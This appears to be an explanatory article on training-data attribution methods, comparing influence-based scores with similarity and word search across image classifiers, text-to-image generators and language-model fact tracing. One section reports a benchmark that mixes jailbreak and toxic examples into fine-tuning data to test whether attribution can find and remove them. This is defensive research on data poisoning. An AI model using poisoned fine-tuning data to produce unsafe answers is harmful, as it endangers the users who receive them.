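The test used 1,235 models from dcbench, a benchmark whose creators planted a known flaw in each training set. The flaw was either too few examples of one kind, a misleading correlation, or wrong labels. The score is the share of the top ten examples in the discovered group that belong to the group affected by the flaw. Domino, the best earlier method on this benchmark, relies on CLIP features for images.

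| Data | Method | Rare examples | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Influence vectors | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Medical images | Influence vectors | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical time series | Influence vectors | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Influence vectors did better in eight of the nine comparisons. Because the right answer was known in advance, this is stronger evidence than showing groups that look coherent. However, the comparisons used groups of errors caused by the training data, where attribution should have an advantage. On a second benchmark with planted flaws, the method found 91% of the flaws, compared with 85% for the best alternative, but it also had a higher false discovery rate (15% compared with 7%).

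One of the groups from ImageNet combined vine snakes with analogue clocks, and the model often misclassified both. When Wang and colleagues looked at the training images that hurt the group most, they saw that each one contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. Someone sorting the test errors by label would have been unlikely to connect the two.

### Principal components and a retraining check

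Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Ilyas and colleagues applied it to the datamodel vectors of the CIFAR-10 training images, after scaling the vectors to equal length. Each component is a list of 50,000 numbers, one per training image, and a target scores highly on the component if its datamodel weights follow the same pattern.

They then looked at the images with the highest and lowest scores on each component. Images at the same end tended to share a feature, such as pose and colouring, in both the training and test sets. Images at opposite ends either shared a feature but had different labels, or shared a label but differed in that feature. This fits the signs of the weights, since the same training images can help one group of targets and hurt the other.

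The datamodel vectors vary in many more directions than network features do. Their first 500 components account for about half of their variation, whereas the first ten components of a trained ResNet-18's features account for 90% according to the main text, or 95% according to a figure caption in the appendix. There are also ten classes, so the network features may mostly record an image's class. Components of the network features no longer looked coherent after the tenth, while the 76th component of the datamodel vectors still did.

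More directions are not always better, because random error in the weights also spreads over many directions. If the weights were pure noise of equal variance, the first 500 components of a 50,000 by 50,000 table would account for about 4% of the variation. They actually account for half, so that half must be mostly real structure, but some of the other half may be noise.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the components reflect how networks make predictions. They picked three at random from the first 50. For each component, they removed the training images whose numbers in it were most positive and retrained. They then measured the margin on the 100 test images with the highest scores, the 100 with the lowest scores, and the whole test set. The margin fell for the first group and rose for the second. Removing the training images whose numbers were most negative had the opposite effect,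 and larger removals had larger effects. The average margin over the whole test set hardly changed in either case.

The components therefore identify training images that matter to particular groups of targets, and the datamodels predicted the size of these effects accurately. But retraining can't confirm that the images in a group share the pose or colouring that someone sees in them. To test that, researchers could show people a few images from one end of a component and ask them to pick out another from the same end. The other choices would be images of the same class.

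## When influential and similar examples differ

Someone could look for the training images behind a prediction by finding the target's nearest neighbours in a network's features instead of using attribution. This search takes milliseconds, so it would be a convenient substitute if both methods returned the same images.

In removal tests on CIFAR-10 by Singla and colleagues, similarity scores from one network did at least as well as datamodels fitted to 10,000 networks. This suggests that the lists of similar and influential examples are often interchangeable in practice, as we would expect if networks learn to recognise a dog mainly from similar dogs.

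*TRAK* takes the opposite view. It says that looking at the top-scored examples can be a useful sanity check but is "often subjective and unreliable", because visual similarity doesn't fully capture one image's effect on the model's output for another. Two of its examples use CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In one, the target's nearest neighbour in CLIP's features, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score. In the other, the target's nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, but the highest TRAK scores went to training pairs with "a couple of animals" in the caption, some of them without giraffes. The target's own caption didn't mention giraffes, so the wording may have mattered more than the animal.

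Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *TRAK* compared methods mainly by LDS, and similarity scores did badly. But LDS adds up the scores of thousands of examples, and similarities are not meant to be added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prediction depends equally on 40 training images, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the target, and that the other 49,960 images are irrelevant but have similarities spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3. Over random halves of the data, the 40 images contribute a standard deviation of about 2.2 to the summed similarity, and the others contribute about 6.5. The sum would therefore correlate at only 0.32 with the true output, even though removing the 40 most similar images would affect the prediction more than removing any other 40.

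### Do the top examples have the right class?

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, wanted to know which scores can support an explanation such as "this is a cat because similar training images were cats". They proposed two minimum requirements:

- **Same class.** The top-ranked training example must belong to the class that the network predicts for the target.
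- **Same subclass.** The researchers randomly merge the original classes into two groups and train a network to predict only the group. For a correctly classified target, the top-ranked training example must come from the target's original class.

In the second test, a group might contain both cats and trucks, and a truck would be a poor explanation for a prediction about a cat. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both tests, gives the expected score of a random ranking as one divided by the number of classes, or 0.1 for ten equally common classes. These are some of Hanawa and colleagues' results:

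| Score used for the ranking | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Influence function, as a cosine | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Last-layer features, dot product | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Last-layer features, cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Features from all layers, cosine | 0.871 | 0.738 |

Replacing a dot product with a cosine improved both scores in every pair. The dot product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by both their lengths. The target vector's length is the same for every training example, so a ranking by dot product depends on the angle and the length of the training example's vector. A few examples with very long gradients can therefore rank near the top for many unrelated targets. The cosine removes this advantage by dividing out the lengths.

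The longest gradients tend to come from examples that the network fits badly. The last-layer formula from the previous section shows how these examples can outrank more similar ones. The target is again a dog with probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0 for ship, so its error list is (0.3, −0.3, 0). Suppose all images have feature lists of the same length, and the feature factor is 10 for a similar dog and 1 for a ship.

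| Training image | Probabilities for dog, cat, ship | Error list | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar dog, fitted well | 0.99, 0.01, 0 | (0.01, −0.01, 0) | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Ship that the network mistakes for a cat | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | (−0.01, −0.98, 0.99) | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The ship's dot product with the target is almost five times the dog's, although its features have little in common with the target's. The score reflects a real effect, since a training step on the ship lowers the network's cat logit and so helps the target slightly. But the same step would help many other images that the network might mistake for cats, so it explains little about this target in particular. The length of the gradient is needed to measure how far an example moves the output, but leaving it out usually gives an explanation more specific to the target.

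The gradient cosine's near-perfect class score is less impressive than it looks, because gradients, unlike features, depend on the training example's label. Searching only among training examples with the predicted label, as Singla and colleagues did, would make feature similarity pass the class test every time. The label helps much less on the subclass test, where the gradient cosine scored 0.753 and the cosine of all the features scored 0.738. The reported spread of these scores was more than ten times that difference.

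Hanawa and colleagues also checked whether each ranking depends on what the network has learned, by comparing the rankings from a trained network and a randomly initialised one. All the gradient scores passed, as did the last-layer cosine. The cosine of all the features failed because its two rankings were too alike, so although it can find similar pictures, its ranking depends little on what the network has learned.

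None of these tests involves removing training examples and retraining the model. Hanawa and colleagues present the class tests as checks on whether users would find an explanation plausible, since users may lose trust in a correct prediction if its explanation makes no sense. An example can pass both class tests without affecting the prediction, or fail them despite being influential.

### Image generators with known influences

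A generated picture has no correct label to compare with, and retraining a large generator without each training image in turn is infeasible. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by adding training images instead of removing them. They tuned an existing text-to-image generator on one photograph of an object or a few pictures in one style, which took about six minutes. They then generated new pictures of that object or in that style, so they knew that the added images had influenced the results. They did this more than 18,000 times and generated over four million pictures.

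To test a set of visual features, they mixed the added images with a million others from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They measured what share of the added images appeared among a generated picture's ten nearest neighbours. A random ranking would place about one in 100,000 of the added images there. Depending on the features, the share ranged from 0.19 to 0.55 for objects and from 0.17 to 0.23 for styles. Features designed to detect copies did poorly, because a generated picture can differ a lot from the image that influenced it. Features designed to describe artistic style also did worse than several general-purpose ones, even on styles.

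This is good evidence that visual search can find some influential images, but the test favours resemblance. Wang and colleagues removed object categories for which the tuned generator didn't reproduce the added object faithfully, which is partly why the remaining pictures resemble the images that influenced them. The test also counts influential images from the generator's original training data as wrong answers. When they instead tuned generators on up to 1,000 unrelated images, the main test's results were less able to predict which features would find those images.

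The same group later ran a removal test. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, start from a generated picture x and make the generator forget it, then look for training images that it has forgotten too:

new parameters = θ + (a/N) × F⁻¹ ∇L(x; θ)

score of i = L(zᵢ; new parameters) − L(zᵢ; θ)

The update raises the loss L on the generated picture x, where a sets the step size and N is the number of training images. The Fisher information F approximates the curvature of the training loss and keeps the update from damaging what the generator has learned about everything else. A training image zᵢ gets a high score if its loss rises a lot. For a small update, the score is roughly proportional to ∇L(zᵢ)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(x), which is an influence function with F in place of the Hessian. Each generated picture needs only one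 short unlearning run, but computing the new loss on every training image is slow.

They tested 110 generated pictures and a generator trained on MSCOCO, a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs. For each picture and each method, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 top-ranked images and trained a new generator from scratch. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, added two more methods and measured the time and storage. The last two columns below give the increase in loss on the generated picture, in thousandths:

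| Ranking | Time per picture | Storage | 500 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| DINO, self-supervised image features | 12 ms | 354 MB | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 3.8 min | 290 GB | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK, a variant with a different loss | 47 s | 30 GB | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning | 2.3 h | 438 MB | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Unlearning with EK-FAC | 2.3 h | 1.9 GB | 5.8 | 10.7 |
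| Features tuned to predict unlearning scores | 19 ms | 354 MB | 5.3 | 9.4 |

Removing random images raises the loss by 3.5 however many are removed, probably because the original generator made the picture and any newly trained one fits it slightly worse. With this baseline subtracted, removing DINO's nearest neighbours had 61% of the effect of removing the first unlearning method's selections at 500 images, and 73% at 4,000. TRAK did better than DINO at 500 images but worse at 4,000. This may be because DINO's neighbours also resemble one another, so removing thousands of them takes out whole clusters of images that could otherwise replace each other.

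The result also depends on how one measures the damage. Wang and colleagues regenerated each picture from the same noise and caption and used CLIP to compare it with the original. After 4,000 removals, the similarity was 0.63 for DINO, 0.64 for the first unlearning method, and 0.79 for random removals. By this measure, plain image search with DINO did as well as the first unlearning method, which takes two hours per picture. The improved version with EK-FAC reduced the similarity further, to 0.58.

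To tune the features, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,000 pictures and used the EK-FAC version of unlearning to rank the 10,000 nearest training images for each. They then trained a small network on top of existing image and text features so that images with high unlearning scores would be close together. Tuning closed about half of the gap between the original features and the slow method at 4,000 removals. So general-purpose features miss some of what makes an image influential, but tuning them for similarity search can capture part of what they miss.

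The 19 milliseconds don't include preparation, which involves ranking 10,000 training images for each of 5,000 pictures. That takes about 970 GPU-hours if the time for unlearning scores is proportional to the number of training images scored. The slow method takes 2.3 hours per picture, so it could trace roughly 420 pictures in that time. The tuned features are therefore worth building only for someone with more pictures than that to trace. Wang and colleagues also built a version for Stable Diffusion, a much larger generator, but retraining it would have taken too much compute. For that model, they checked only that the tuned features agreed with the unlearning scores, which doesn't confirm that the scores are right.

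### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

In language models, lists of influential and similar examples differ most clearly in fact tracing, the search for the training texts behind a factual answer. FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark by Akyürek and colleagues, labels each of its short texts with the facts it contains and each question with the fact needed to answer it. Researchers fine-tune a language model on the texts and keep only the questions that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They then use the method being tested to rank the texts for each question.

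BM25, a standard search formula, is the obvious competitor to attribution. It scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. *TRAK* compared the methods in an experiment with mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters. It used mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the rank of a correct text, so a method scores 1 if it always ranks a correct text first and 0.5 if it always ranks one second.

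| Method | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.77 |
| TRAK | 0.42 |
| TracIn | 0.09 |

By this measure, word search was clearly better than attribution. *TRAK* then removed texts, fine-tuned the model again and measured how much its accuracy fell on 50 questions that it had originally answered correctly, averaged over eight models:

| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 34% |
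| Texts that state the fact, according to the benchmark | 12% |
| Highest BM25 scores | 10% |

The order reversed, and removing every text that supposedly stated the fact did little harm, so the model must have had other ways to reach most of the answers. *TRAK* suggests that a model could combine "the largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt", although neither text alone says which country the largest pyramid is in. It could also learn a pattern of wording, such as that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian, and apply it to Korea. The benchmark's labels may also contain errors, though according to *TRAK*, errors alone probably don't explain such a large difference.

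*TRAK* attributes its low retrieval score to the benchmark. That explanation is fair if the goal is to find what caused an answer. But a reader who wants a source for a claim needs a text that states it, and BM25's higher score is an advantage for that purpose.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts in an eight-billion-parameter model back to its pretraining text and found the same split at a larger scale. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact, while their gradient method was better at finding passages that affect the model's predictions. They measured this effect by giving the model one extra training step on a passage, which is a weaker test than removing the passage and retraining. The two kinds of passage became more alike as models grew and trained on more text.

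Grosse, Bae and colleagues (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023) compared the most influential training texts across model sizes. These texts often shared words or phrases with the output of small models, but were more often related by theme or reasoning to the output of larger ones, up to 52 billion parameters. Searching by word overlap would therefore miss more of what influences a large model. They also found that a text's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order, although a word search that ignores order would score both versions the same. These findings rest on influence scores that nobody checked by retraining the large models.

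Together, these two papers suggest that influential texts can become more likely to state the relevant fact while sharing fewer words with the output. The papers used different models, questions and scores, so their results are only loosely comparable.

### When the words no longer match

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, argue that earlier fact-tracing benchmarks favoured word search because the correct texts usually share words with the question. To reduce this advantage, they replaced the correct answer with a false one in half of the training examples for each of 20 answers, for instance changing Microsoft to Google. They then took new questions on which the trained model consistently gave the false answer, and checked whether each method could find the training examples that supported it. Recall is the share of these examples that a method ranks in its top 50.

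| Method | Recall, Pythia 1B | Reciprocal rank, Pythia 1B | Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | Reciprocal rank, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.771 | 0.313 | 0.826 |
| Feature cosine | 0.376 | 0.790 | 0.625 | 0.965 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.768 | 0.226 | 0.303 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.836 | 0.626 | 0.970 |

In Jiao and colleagues' tests, the gradient cosine beat BM25 word search on both models, but on the larger one it was practically tied with feature similarity. The gradient dot product did worse than BM25 on the larger model, which fits the problem with gradient length that Hanawa and colleagues' results suggest. These results support a narrower claim than Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution consistently does better than both word search and feature similarity.

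The benchmark also tests whether methods can find unsafe training examples. Jiao and colleagues added fewer than 100 of these to 10,000 harmless conversations and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. They ranked the training data, removed the top 30 examples and fine-tuned again. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table compares feature similarity with LESS, which uses the cosine similarity between gradients. A detection score of 1 means that every unsafe example ranked above every harmless one.

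| Source of unsafe examples | Detection score, features | Detection score, LESS | Unsafe answers before removal | After removal by features | After removal by LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.989 | 0.499 | 40.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| XSTest | 0.999 | 0.615 | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.980 | 0.767 | 60.0% | 74.0% | 55.3% |

Feature similarity identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, yet removing the examples LESS selected led to fewer unsafe answers in all three cases. The examples easiest to recognise as unsafe may not do the most damage. However, removing 30 unsafe examples should not raise the rate of unsafe answers from 60% to 74%, so the results are probably very noisy. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five sets of answers, which doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Repeating each removal with several seeds would show whether LESS's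 advantage is real.

Resemblance can also mislead both kinds of method. A refusal has much the same topic and style as an unsafe answer. When Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals to similar requests, the average detection score on this model fell from 0.989 to 0.585 for feature similarity and from 0.567 to 0.442 for the gradient cosine. The score for Wildguard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. A classifier may be a better choice than similarity or attribution when someone can describe what they are looking for.

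### Choosing a method

The right starting point depends on what someone wants to do with the list:

| Job | Cheapest adequate method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Find duplicates | Nearest neighbours in pretrained image features, or a text search | Add altered copies of known examples to the collection and count how many the search finds |
| Find examples that explain a prediction | Gradient cosine from one trained network | Repeat with another seed, then retrain without the top examples and compare with random ones of the same class |
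| Find points to remove | Self-supervised similarity within the target's class | Retrain about 20 networks without the set and see whether the average margin is below zero |

Attribution is a poor first choice for finding duplicates, because a copy can have almost no influence on the prediction. But feature search can miss cropped or recoloured pictures, so if a datamodel already exists, its largest weights are also worth inspecting.

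For explanations, the gradient cosine can separate a similar dog from a cat in the same pose because it accounts for the training labels and can be negative. Feature similarity gives both a high score. If an explanation is only meant to show comparable cases, they don't need to be tested by retraining the model, but its author shouldn't claim that the prediction depended on them. If the reader wants a text that states the fact in a language model's answer, BM25 is the better tool.

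Similarity within the class is a reasonable first method for choosing images to remove, because it needs only one feature network and did well on CIFAR-10. If removing its set doesn't flip the prediction, or the set is too large to inspect, TRAK is the next method to try, with as many networks as the compute budget allows. The two methods can find different sets, and the smaller one that passes the check gives the better upper bound. With ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, testing one set from each method and a random set from the same class requires training 60 networks, which takes about 34 minutes on one GPU. If the prediction is already wrong, similarity within the correct class will mostly find images that were helping, so the images to remove are those with strongly negative attribution scores.

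Most people working with large language models can't afford to retrain them, so for them the top-scored examples are only candidates. They could test these examples on a smaller model trained on the same text, but Grosse and colleagues' results suggest that the smaller model may depend on different passages.
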